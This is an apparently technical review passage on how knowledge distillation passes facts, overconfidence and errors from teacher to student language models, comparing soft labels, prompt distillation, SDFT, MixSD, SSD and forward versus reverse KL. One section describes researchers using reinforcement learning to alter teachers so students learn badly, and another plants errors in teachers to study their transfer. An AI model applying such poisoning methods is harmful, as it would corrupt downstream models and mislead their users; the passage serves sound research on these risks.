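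If a teacher gives the correct birth year a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest over other years, a student that matches it perfectly will write a wrong year 30% of the time under random sampling. A hard label on the correct year would seem to be better in this case. However, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not hallucination, and one of their successful variants gives the hard label more weight when the teacher is more confident. If the teacher is confident about the wrong year, this variant pushes the student harder towards the error.

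### Copying answers without the knowledge behind them

In a 2023 talk summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted the opposite. He expected small models trained on a larger model's output, as Stanford's Alpaca was, to hallucinate more because this training can teach them to answer without having the relevant facts. His example was a training question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". A model that already has this fact learns to report it, but a model without it learns to produce an answer anyway, even though the training answer is true.

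Leo Gao had published a more general version in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model will become overconfident if it imitates a demonstrator who knows more than it does, and underconfident if the demonstrator knows less. By this argument, a more knowledgeable teacher can make a student less honest, because the teacher answers more questions that the student has no basis for answering.

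In the best-known experiment on copying ChatGPT, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's first LLaMA models on two kinds of data. One was a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and answers that users had posted online or researchers had gathered. The other was 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test about topics in Wikipedia. The table shows closed-book accuracy on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

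| Training data | LLaMA 7B, % correct | LLaMA 13B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The broadly trained students sounded much more capable than they were. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA's responses had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% for both ChatGPT and a student trained on the most data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. When asked how one family of reinforcement-learning methods improves on an older one, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

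Gudibande and colleagues cite Schulman and Gao to warn against training a model on knowledge it lacks. Their results are consistent with that warning but don't test it. The score counts only answers that match the reference exactly, and the researchers suspect that training on conversations conflicts with a test that requires answers of a few words. Some of the fall from 17% to 10% may therefore be due to the form of the answers. They also didn't count abstentions, so it's unclear whether the students guessed more often than before.

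Copying answers to similar questions raised accuracy, but 6,000 pairs could contain few of the tested facts. Most of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer such questions with facts the model already had, so it is weak evidence against Schulman's claim. A student that gets 22% right may still invent answers to most of the rest. Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues tested Schulman's claim more directly, because they sorted training questions by what the model knew. Kaplan and colleagues' evidence against a habit of answering covers only facts the model had known.

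Soft labels don't remove this risk, because they reflect the teacher's uncertainty, not the student's. Suppose a large teacher assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct birthday of an obscure composer. The soft label is then almost the same as a hard one, however little information the student has about the composer. If the student can't distinguish such people, it spreads its probability across the calendar. Those probabilities reflect its lack of information quite well, but the student still outputs a date because the teacher's answers almost never included "I don't know".

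A student can therefore be overconfident in two ways. It may give a false answer too high a probability, or it may state a low-probability guess as firmly as its teacher states a fact. The argument for soft labels concerns the first, and the warnings by Schulman and Gao mostly concern the second.

### Teachers that are too sure

Soft labels can also make a student overconfident in the first sense if the teacher's probabilities are too high. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured this on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Confidence here is the probability a model gives its preferred option, averaged over the test. A well-calibrated model's confidence is about equal to its accuracy. The probe in the third row is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations.

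| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| Probe of the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 points |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

Both students trained on soft labels, so soft labels alone don't prevent overconfidence. The accuracy of the probabilities in the labels also matters. The better labels reduced the student's gap by about 15 points but raised its accuracy by less than three points. If both students answered every question, the better-calibrated one would still get about 71 in 100 wrong, compared with 73 for the other. Calibration would reduce false answers much more if the student could decline to answer when its confidence was low.

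*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that raising an overconfident teacher's temperature is often not enough, because the flattened distribution can still peak on the wrong answer, which the student then learns. Students also inherit such faults when the teacher is the same model as the student. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), students that learned to state their confidence reproduced the errors in whichever confidence scores they trained on. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes students that learn a teacher's certainty without the evidence in the teacher's prompt.

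In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested whether teachers favour the right answers when they score a student's own text. They sampled 16 responses per question from the student and compared right with wrong ones. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, the distillation loss favoured the wrong response in 60% of cases when Qwen3-8B taught a 1.7B student, and in 66% when Qwen3-32B was the teacher. On hard mathematics problems, the figures were 39% and 38%. A larger teacher therefore does not reliably prevent bad guidance.

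They then used reinforcement learning to alter teachers so that students would learn badly from them. The altered Gemma 3 12B kept its accuracy, but a 4B student that learned from it fell from 69% to 28% on a test of common-sense questions. Zhan and colleagues read the failed answers with another model's help and describe many as "overconfident hallucinations". They suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and that the student learned to guess through distillation.

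This hypothesis concerns teachers that the team deliberately made harmful, and the paper doesn't measure the students' confidence. Its evidence is that a student often gets a question right at least once in 16 attempts but not in the majority vote. Answers that vary so much suggest low probabilities behind a confident tone, which is overconfidence in the second sense. An undamaged student can show the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to a common exam-style test, the original Gemma student scored 31% by majority vote and 68% when one correct attempt was enough, a larger gap than the damaged student's 19% and 45%.

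### How much of a teacher's uncertainty survives

When a student copies a teacher's answers, the number of answers per question affects how much of the teacher's uncertainty it can learn. For example, a teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4. If the developer samples one answer, the student trains on only one city and may learn to give it a probability near 1. With five samples, the share of "Paris" answers will usually be closer to 0.6, and its standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.22.

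Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied this on biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. In one experiment, students trained on one answer per question gave noticeably less varied responses than the teacher. In another, which compared 20 students with the teacher, the students' responses varied slightly more. The paper's general conclusion is that training on single answers makes students too narrow, but its results on language models are mixed.

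Using more answers per question brought the students' responses closer to the reference answers. The average similarity was 0.319 with one answer per question, 0.353 with five, and 0.365 with the best method. Cui and Pei call this a reduction in hallucination, but the score compares the general meaning of two texts, so a response with one wrong drug name or date can still score high. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

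Their best method combines the teacher's and the student's estimates, giving more weight to whichever varies less. In the simple case of a single number, the teacher's weight is

w_T = (1 / σ_T²) / (1 / σ_T² + 1 / σ_S²)

where σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of the two models' answers. If the teacher's variance is 1 and the student's is 4, the teacher gets a weight of 0.8. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to token probabilities and suppresses training updates when the teacher is less certain than the student. It reports gains across eight teacher–student pairs in instruction following, chat, programming and mathematics. Both methods protect a student from a hesitant teacher, but a teacher that repeats the same false answer every time has low variance and gets more influence.

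Soft labels may also make it harder for a student to learn facts that appear only once or twice in the training text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that a small Pythia model trained by distillation could reproduce 0.07% of the tested web passages word for word, compared with 0.17% after ordinary fine-tuning. A higher temperature lowered the rate further. The distilled student predicted new text better, so it had not simply learned less. But a student can't work out a person's birthday from general patterns and has to memorise it, so a method that discourages memorising passages might also discourage memorising such facts. The study measured copied text and didn't test recall of rare facts.

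Any of these problems can occur without showing up in the distillation loss. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) proves this for small artificial networks in which the truth depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. As that factor becomes more important, the student's error against the truth grows, while its training and its error against the teacher stay exactly the same. Finding such errors requires reference answers that don't come from the teacher.

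## A model taught by a copy of itself that has the document

A larger teacher can't help with a fact that no model has stored, such as the city where a small company repairs its products. But most models can answer a question about that fact if the prompt includes a document containing it. Several methods therefore use a copy of the model that has the document as the teacher. They give the same question to a second copy without the document, and train it to answer as if it had the document too.

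Researchers first used this technique to train instructions, personas and conversational style into models. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) applied it to facts in ordinary documents and called it prompt distillation.

### One fact, step by step

Suppose a memo states that Tarnby Kettles, an invented company, moved its repair workshop from Leeds to Hull in March 2025. Prompt distillation would put this fact into the model's weights as follows.

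1. With the memo in its prompt, the model writes questions that make sense without it, such as "Where does Tarnby Kettles repair its products?"
2. With the memo and one question in its prompt, the model writes an answer: "Tarnby Kettles repairs its products in Hull."
3. The software runs the model over this answer twice. The teacher's prompt contains the memo and the question, while the student's contains only the question. Each run gives a probability distribution at every position in the answer.
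4. The software computes the forward KL between teacher and student at each position and averages it over the answer.
5. It adjusts a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights, to reduce that average. The original weights stay fixed, so switching off the adapter turns the student back into the teacher, and one copy of the model in memory is enough.

For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1 / N) Σ KL(Tᵢ ‖ Sᵢ)

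Some made-up probabilities show where the pressure to change comes from. Just before the name of the city, the two copies might predict:

| Next token | Teacher, with memo | Student, without memo |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Leeds | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.91 |

If "anything else" is treated as a single token, the forward KL here is about 4.25 nats. One position earlier, the teacher might give "in" a probability of 0.90 and the student 0.88, a divergence of only 0.002 nats. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from the word that depends on the memo. SFT on the same sentence would also push the probability of "in" towards 1, although the memo doesn't affect that choice.

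Kujanpää and colleagues used a temperature of 2 when comparing the copies, which would flatten the teacher's probabilities in the table to 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. They also sampled the written answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the answers more varied but sometimes wrong. If a sampled answer says "Leeds", SFT trains the student on Leeds as the correct answer. Prompt distillation uses the sampled answer only for the positions at which to compare the copies, and the teacher still gives Hull a probability of 0.95 at the position where "Leeds" appears.

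### Product reviews and retrieval

One test used 207 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 test questions about them. Llama-3-8B wrote 30 times as many training questions, without seeing the test questions. SFT used the same training questions, with answers sampled at a low temperature to keep them accurate. For RAG, a search system placed the seven most relevant reviews in the prompt. Llama-3-8B also graded the answers, and a second, stricter measure checked whether each response contained a reference answer word for word.

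| Method | Judged correct, % | Word-for-word match, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training or documents | 22.1 | 12.5 |
| Continued pretraining on the reviews | 39.5 | 27.2 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 51.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 59.1 |
| RAG | 86.3 | 65.5 |
| Prompt distillation with RAG | 88.5 | 69.9 |
| Right review always in the prompt | 94.7 | – |

Prompt distillation clearly beats SFT on both measures but ties with RAG only on the first. Kujanpää and colleagues note that word-for-word matching favours RAG, since a model can copy phrases from the reviews in its prompt. The tie depends on the search system, whose mistakes lower RAG's score by about eight points compared with always having the right review. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs, RAG scored 79.5%, the best closed-book result was 73.7%, and combining the two methods gave 82.1%.

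The grades don't separate false answers from abstentions, and the untrained model often declined to answer. For example, when asked about the date Habib Essid, a Tunisian prime minister, proposed his cabinet, it said it could find no information about him. If the grades are right, at most 13.9% of the answers about Amazon reviews were false after prompt distillation. Training could have increased the number of false answers only if the untrained model had abstained on more than 64% of the questions. The paper doesn't report how often it abstained.

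A response graded as correct can also contain a false statement. The grader's instructions include an example of an acceptable answer that names the right baseball team but adds another team that isn't among the reference answers. A hand check of 1,000 grades found only 2.2% clearly wrong, mostly correct answers that the grader had rejected, but such a check may miss errors in details that the question didn't ask about.

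### Larger teachers and lost abilities

A larger model was usually a worse teacher than a copy of the student. When Llama-3-70B wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities, the 8B student scored 84.0% on the Amazon questions, compared with 86.1% when it learned from a copy of itself. For Qwen2.5-14B, using a 72B teacher lowered the score from 85.5% to 81.7%. But the 70B teacher helped on questions about Reddit posts, and Qwen2.5-3B did better when a 14B model wrote the answers.

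Kujanpää and colleagues attribute the usual result to differences in style. Since the fact is in the memo, a larger teacher adds little except its own phrasing, which the student then also has to learn. They found some support for this by comparing answers written by Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, using Llama-3-8B as both student and teacher in each case. The average divergence between the two copies was 1.49 nats on Llama's own answers and 1.06 on Qwen's, so adding the document changed Llama's predictions more on its own answers. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation.

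Prompt distillation also damaged other abilities. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with prompt distillation and to 31.9% with SFT. To limit the loss, the team filled half of each training batch with general instructions and responses. Neither copy has a document for these, so the KL term keeps the student close to the original model, much as the frozen snapshot does in Kaplan and colleagues' remedy. This regularisation raised the MMLU-Pro score to 37.2% but lowered the score on the Amazon questions by about one point.

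A larger run used 200 training questions per test question, a specialised question-writing model and a single pass over the data. With regularisation, it reached 89.4% on the Amazon questions and 37.9% on MMLU-Pro. It beat RAG when scored by the grader, but was still two points behind when scored by word-for-word matching.

### Training on the student's own answers

Prompt distillation is off-policy. The student trains on answers the teacher wrote with the memo in its prompt, but when a user asks about Tarnby Kettles, the student has to continue its own text, which it writes without the memo.

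*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch with Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. The student writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher, which has the article and a worked answer in its prompt, then gives its probabilities at each position in the student's text. The derivation uses the reverse KL, but the forward KL worked best in practice.

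The teacher's weights also change during training. After each step, the software updates them by

teacher weights ← α × student weights + (1 − α) × teacher weights

with α between 0.01 and 0.05. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned, while using the student's latest weights made training unstable.

The team tested SDFT with Qwen2.5-7B and Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers. The strict score requires every detail to be right, and the lenient score requires some correct information and no incorrect statements. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without naming the events.

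| Method | Strict, % | Lenient, % | Indirect questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or documents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Right article always in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The lenient score is more informative about hallucination than ordinary accuracy is. According to the grader, GPT-5-mini, none of the SDFT model's answers to the direct questions contained an error. Up to 5% of the SFT model's answers did, though some of these may have been unhelpful rather than false.

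SDFT depends heavily on the worked answers. When the teacher had only the article, the strict score fell to 75%, which is below SFT. Prompt distillation needs only documents, but SDFT also needs a person or a strong model to write correct answers first. It also needs a capable student, because the teacher is a copy of the student and has to make good use of the extra information. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model but beat it by four points with a 7B model and seven with a 14B model.

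Writing new answers throughout training makes SDFT expensive. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

SDFT students also sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no document. Of the five answers that Kujanpää and colleagues print from a model trained by prompt distillation, four begin with "According to the text" or "According to the article". Such phrases mislead the user about where the answer came from, even when the answer is right. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these phrases by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss.

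### Mixing the two copies

*MIXSD* (2026) starts from a different problem, the damage that SFT does to a model's other abilities. It attributes this damage to target answers that the model itself would be very unlikely to write. Its method, MixSD, therefore has two copies of the original model write the training text together. One has the correct answer in its prompt and the other has only the question. Both continue the same shared text, and a random draw decides which copy's token to keep:

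- with probability 1 − λ, keep the informed copy's token
- with probability λ, keep the uninformed copy's token

The student then trains on the finished text with hard labels. With λ = 0.3, the informed copy would choose the city for Tarnby's workshop 70% of the time. Otherwise the text might say London. The software checks each finished answer against the reference. If the answer is wrong, the software tries up to ten more times and discards the example if every attempt fails.

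The main test used invented facts about 50 people, places, organisations and other entities. Recall in the table is accuracy on the training questions, which are easier to answer than new questions about the same facts. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The on-policy method in the third row resembles SDFT, but its teacher is frozen.

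| Training | Qwen3-8B recall, % | Qwen3-8B general ability | Qwen3-1.7B recall, % | Qwen3-1.7B general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.2 | 0 | 56.5 |
| SFT | 100 | 46.1 | 99 | 14.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 61.8 | 99 | 5.1 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 96 | 8.6 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 99 | 70.0 | 100 | 39.9 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 72.4 | 97 | 40.3 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 73 | 70.8 | 71 | 36.1 |

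At λ = 0, the informed copy writes every token, so there is no mixing. For the 8B model, this setting alone recovered most of the general ability lost with SFT, and mixing added a few points. The 1.7B model depended much more on mixing, and even with it lost more than a quarter of its general ability.

The paper's explanation for this is only partly convincing. The original 8B model gave a probability below 0.034% to 42% of the tokens in the SFT answers, compared with 5% of the tokens in the MixSD answers at λ = 0.3. But the number of such tokens fell only from 1,027 to 959, so the share fell mainly because the MixSD answers were several times longer. Surrounding a new fact with the model's usual prose may therefore matter more than removing unlikely tokens.

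On real questions from SimpleQA, MixSD preserved general ability but taught fewer facts than SFT. After one pass over the data, the 8B model trained with MixSD at λ = 0.3 answered 9.0% of the training questions correctly, compared with 16.8% after SFT and 2.5% before training. It scored 66.9 on general ability, compared with 30.4 after SFT.

MixSD takes less compute than on-policy training because the two copies write the training text once, before training begins. The paper reports that its on-policy comparison used about eight times as much compute per example, but it wrote eight answers to each question. SDFT writes only one, so the extra compute it needs over MixSD should be smaller.

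### Using the teacher where the copies disagree

MixSD chooses between the copies at random, even though the document affects only some of the words. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the teacher's words only where the two copies disagree strongly.

Their method, Speculative Self-Distillation (SSD), is meant to avoid a weakness of on-policy training. Suppose the student writes that Tarnby Kettles repairs its products "in London, where a small team of engineers does the work". The loss still pushes the student towards "Hull" where it wrote "London". But the later words depend on London and the memo has little bearing on them, so the teacher mostly agrees with the student there. The student is also unlikely to produce that continuation again once it has learned to write "Hull".

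Talaei and colleagues measured this effect on an article about Cyclone Ditwah. On the student's answers, the divergence between the copies fell from 1.5–2 nats near the beginning to about 0.5 by the 75th token. It stayed higher on the teacher's answers. Training on the teacher's answers (off-policy) took about a fifth as many tokens to reach 78% accuracy as training on the student's own (on-policy). But on-policy training ended with higher accuracy, which supports SDFT's use of the student's own text for learning facts.

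SSD usually measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(T ‖ M) + ½ KL(S ‖ M)

Here M is the average of the teacher's and student's distributions. The JSD is zero when the two distributions match and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the JSD is above a threshold τ, the teacher writes the next token, and otherwise the student does. With the made-up probabilities for Hull, Leeds and everything else, the JSD is about 0.60. The team used thresholds of 0.3 for a fictional company's memo and 0.5 for the cyclone article, so the teacher would write the city at either threshold. At the word "in", the JSD is below 0.001, so the student would write it.

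The forward KL loss still covers every token, whether the teacher or the student wrote it. A threshold near zero makes training almost entirely off-policy, and one above 0.69 makes it fully on-policy. The two copies disagree less often as the student learns. On the company memo, the teacher's share of the tokens fell from as much as 43% early in training to between 1% and 5% at the end.

In these experiments, the teacher's prompt contained the question and its correct answer but not the document. SSD therefore needs prepared answers, as SDFT and MixSD do.

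With Qwen3-4B, SSD used 48% fewer training tokens than on-policy distillation on the company memo, 38% fewer on the cyclone article and 69% fewer on chemistry questions. Its accuracy was 1.35 points lower on the memo and almost the same on the other two. On the chemistry questions, SSD matched the best on-policy accuracy in about 130 minutes, compared with 414 for on-policy distillation. However, SSD used a second GPU for the teacher, so it took 260 GPU-minutes, which is 37% less GPU time for a 69% reduction in elapsed time. Off-policy training is still much faster, at about 11 minutes per million tokens compared with 41 for SSD or on-policy training.

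The team tested forgetting by training Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions. The third column is the average of six tests of general ability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions.

| Training | Chemistry, % | General ability | TruthfulQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 |
| Off-policy distillation | 65.3 | 59.3 | 41.1 |
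| On-policy distillation | 71.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 |
| SSD | 73.5 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

SSD caused the least forgetting here, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Its learning rate was lower than that of the other methods, which could itself have reduced forgetting. On-policy training also did better in Shenfeld and colleagues' own experiment with the same model and chemistry questions, where SDFT scored 70.2% and general ability fell by only one point, from 65.5 to 64.5. The evidence for SSD's advantage in training time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces forgetting more.

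### False answers outside the documents

All four studies mostly measure recall of the training material and general ability. *MIXSD* comes closest to measuring hallucination on other subjects, because it sorts the wrong answers on its general tests by type. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B got almost every question wrong on MMLU, the exam-style predecessor of MMLU-Pro. About half of its wrong answers contained an invented name from the training data. A model trained on the smaller set answered an arithmetic question with the made-up place name "Ormavel Valley".

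With MixSD, invented names appeared in at most 3.4% of the wrong answers, and most of the rest were ordinary reasoning mistakes. But the model still gave far more wrong answers than before training. At λ = 0.3, its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, SFT on chemistry lowered Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score from 47.9% to 36.8%, while SDFT lowered it only to 46.5%. This suggests that SDFT does less damage to a model's ability to recognise familiar falsehoods. But the test is multiple-choice, so it doesn't show how often a model would abstain. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report the score after training on the disaster articles, where the aim was to add facts.

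None of the studies measured how often the student answers questions about facts missing from both the training documents and the original model. There is reason to expect it to answer too often, because the teacher usually has the answer in its prompt and so gives the student few examples of declining. Kujanpää and colleagues' regularisation might preserve some of the original model's tendency to decline, but they did not test this. For example, the student might still name a city when asked where a company absent from every memo repairs its products, and it might begin its answer with "According to the text".

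## Which facts and errors pass from teacher to student

Prompt distillation, SDFT and SSD all taught facts with the forward KL, but much on-policy distillation uses the reverse KL. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this choice largely determines what a student learns in training runs of ordinary length. The forward KL passes on facts that the student lacks, along with the teacher's occasional mistakes.

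### How strongly each loss changes the student

At a position with two possible tokens, a and b, the teacher gives a the probability q and the student gives it p. The student's log-odds for a, written logit p, are log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the raw score of a minus the raw score of b.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the slope of the forward KL with respect to a raw score as the student's probability minus the teacher's. A training step with learning rate η moves each score against its slope, so the score of a changes by η(q − p) and the score of b by −η(q − p). The log-odds therefore change by

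forward KL: 2η (q − p)

For the reverse KL, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, derive the slope for token a as

S(a) × [log(S(a) / T(a)) − reverse KL]

With two tokens, the part in brackets simplifies to (1 − p)(logit p − logit q). The slope for b is the same size with the opposite sign, so the log-odds change by

reverse KL: 2η p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Both changes are zero when p equals q, so the two losses have the same target. But the second formula contains the factor p, so the change it gives is tiny for a token that the student almost never writes. The table shows the change in log-odds per unit of learning rate for a new fact that the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 and for a mistake that the teacher makes a fifth of the time.

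| Token | Teacher's q | Student's p | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| New fact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| Teacher's mistake | 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| Teacher's mistake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first row repeats the earlier example of a missing fact, where the forward KL has about a hundred times the effect of the reverse KL. For the mistake that the student almost never makes, the ratio is about 50. Once the student gives either token a probability of 0.1, the two losses differ by a factor of two or less.

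### New skills without new facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested facts and skills separately. Their facts were random lookup tables that mapped each pair of digits to a third digit, so the model could not work out the entries from a rule. Each question named a table and gave two four-digit numbers, and the model had to look up all four pairs of digits.

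The skill was combining several lookups. In a chain, each step uses the previous step's result. In a branching tree, the model works out separate branches and then combines their results. The students began with 20 tables and could already do chains. One teacher, a copy of the student, then learned five more tables, and another learned to work through trees.

The students trained on text they had generated, using the reverse KL. Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights, students with the skill teacher solved an average of 79.1% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in training, compared with 0.7% when the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. Students with the fact teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the five new tables and 0.5% of seven-step chains that used them.

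An answer counted as correct only if all four digits were right, so the score misses some partial learning. In one example, the student gives 0135 instead of 8135. But when the students had 32 attempts at each question, they found the right answer at least once for only 15.7% of the questions, so they rarely assigned much probability to the complete answer.

With students still training on their own text, switching to the forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Training on the teacher's text gave 54.1% and 93.0%, so for these short facts it hardly mattered which model wrote the text. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since on-policy distillation did teach new knowledge with the forward KL.

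The failures under the reverse KL looked like hallucinations. The students followed the format step by step and gave an answer, but the values they looked up were wrong. Tang and Yang report accuracy, and their format did not let the students abstain.

The study also used 809 real questions about facts that became public in 2026. A teacher fine-tuned on these questions answered 84.6% of them correctly. After reverse-KL training on the same questions, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. By contrast, training with a mathematics teacher raised its student's accuracy on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. This part of the study did not include forward-KL training, so it confirms that reverse KL failed to pass on real facts but does not show whether forward KL would succeed.

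For reasoning, the direction of the KL matters much less. On unseen trees, Qwen3-4B scored 76.8% with the reverse KL and 76.4% with the forward KL. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports that the reverse KL scored one to two points higher in self-distillation for reasoning.

Some losses combine forward and reverse KL. ToDi, which weights the two separately for each token in the vocabulary, did better than either alone, with 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on unseen trees. Entropy-aware distillation, which adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, reached only 13.7% on the tables. This is probably because the teacher is not uncertain about facts it has memorised, so the method adds little forward KL where it would help the student.

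### An error planted in the teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with mistakes. Their models received eight items and had to return a JSON list with a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to end the list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their samples. The students, from four model families, made this error in at most one of 808 samples.

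The students then trained on their own text for 42 steps. Training with the forward KL raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while training with the reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05. The same contrast appeared when the teacher listed an item twice, and when it sometimes wrote database queries that asked for two results instead of one. The query error is the closest to a factual one, because the query runs normally but returns the wrong answer. The teacher made it in 12.9% of samples, students trained with the forward KL in 13.5%, and students trained with the reverse KL in none of 1,700. These figures count errors, so they are more direct evidence about false output than accuracy scores.

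To test the cause, the researchers changed the size of the reverse-KL update only at the point where the list could end early. When they made it as large as the forward-KL update, the error appeared in 20% of one student's samples and 24% of another's. The weak update at that point was therefore enough to explain the difference between forward and reverse KL. But reverse KL kept the error out only narrowly, since tripling its original update there produced the error in 7% of the first student's samples.

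In another test, the teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's identifier with a particular made-up one. After forward-KL training, the student never wrote that identifier in 2,400 samples, but in 12.3% of them it wrote some other identifier that was not in the prompt. It had learned to make faithfulness errors without learning the teacher's specific error. After reverse-KL training, the student made no faithfulness errors.

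### When the reverse KL lets errors through

With longer training, the reverse KL protected less well and in some runs only delayed the error. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs with the reverse KL had picked up the early ending at about the teacher's rate. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs did so.

It also passed on errors that the student already made, even if very rarely. In a Qwen3 student that began with the error in 0.11% of its samples, the error rate rose 11.7 points within 42 steps, while in one that began at 0.05% it rose only one point. For a second pair of models, the threshold lay between 0.09% and 0.33%. The factor p in the formula would lead us to expect this, but the formula is only a rough guide because it treats each raw score as independent, while in a real network the same weights affect many positions. Li and colleagues found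 that it predicted the direction of the change and the final error rate well, but not the speed.

Shared weights can also connect a rare error to a common one. In one test, the student often ran past the end of the list. The teacher's probabilities corrected this but also made the student end the list too early in 9% of samples, which it had never done before. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun without causing early endings.

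The common practice of testing models on greedy answers can miss such errors, because a mistake with a probability of 0.2 usually doesn't appear in those answers. The Qwen3 students' greedy outputs stayed almost perfect, while their random samples contained the error at about the teacher's rate. A factual test that takes one greedy answer per question could likewise miss a false date that users see in one answer out of five.

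### The trade-off between learning facts and copying errors

Both formulas depend only on the probabilities that the two models give a token, not on whether the token is true. In these tests, one setting passed on both new facts and a rare error, and the other passed on neither. The comparison is loose, because no experiment tested both on the same students, and Tang and Yang trained for far more steps than the 42 in *ErrOPD*. But the low probability that the student itself gave these tokens accounts for much of both results.

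Under the forward KL, the teacher's confidence affects which facts and errors the student repeats. If the student matches its teacher, it gives a fact with a probability of 0.9 most of the time and an error with a probability of 0.2 only a fifth of the time. Greedy decoding would then output the fact and hide the error. But a false statement to which the teacher assigns 0.9 passes on as easily as a true one, just as students inherit an overconfident teacher's probabilities.

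Using only a little forward KL does not avoid the problem. When Li and colleagues tried a loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL, 9.6% of samples still ended early.

Leaving doubtful questions out of the training set may not be enough either, because soft labels can teach the student facts it never trained on. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, show this with a teacher that multiplies each of d inputs by its own weight and adds up the results. The teacher's raw score on one example gives one equation in the d weights. With d suitable examples, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce everything the teacher memorised, including answers to examples the student never saw. A hard label gives only the sign of the score, which reveals much less.

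In an experiment with GPT-2, a student model learned some of its teacher's memorised labels without training on them. The teacher had memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each with one of 1,000 arbitrary labels. The student then trained on the teacher's soft labels for 80% of the sequences. It gave the right label for 65.2% of the remaining sequences, while random guessing would get 0.1%. When the student trained on only 20% of the sequences, it still got 21.3% of the others right.

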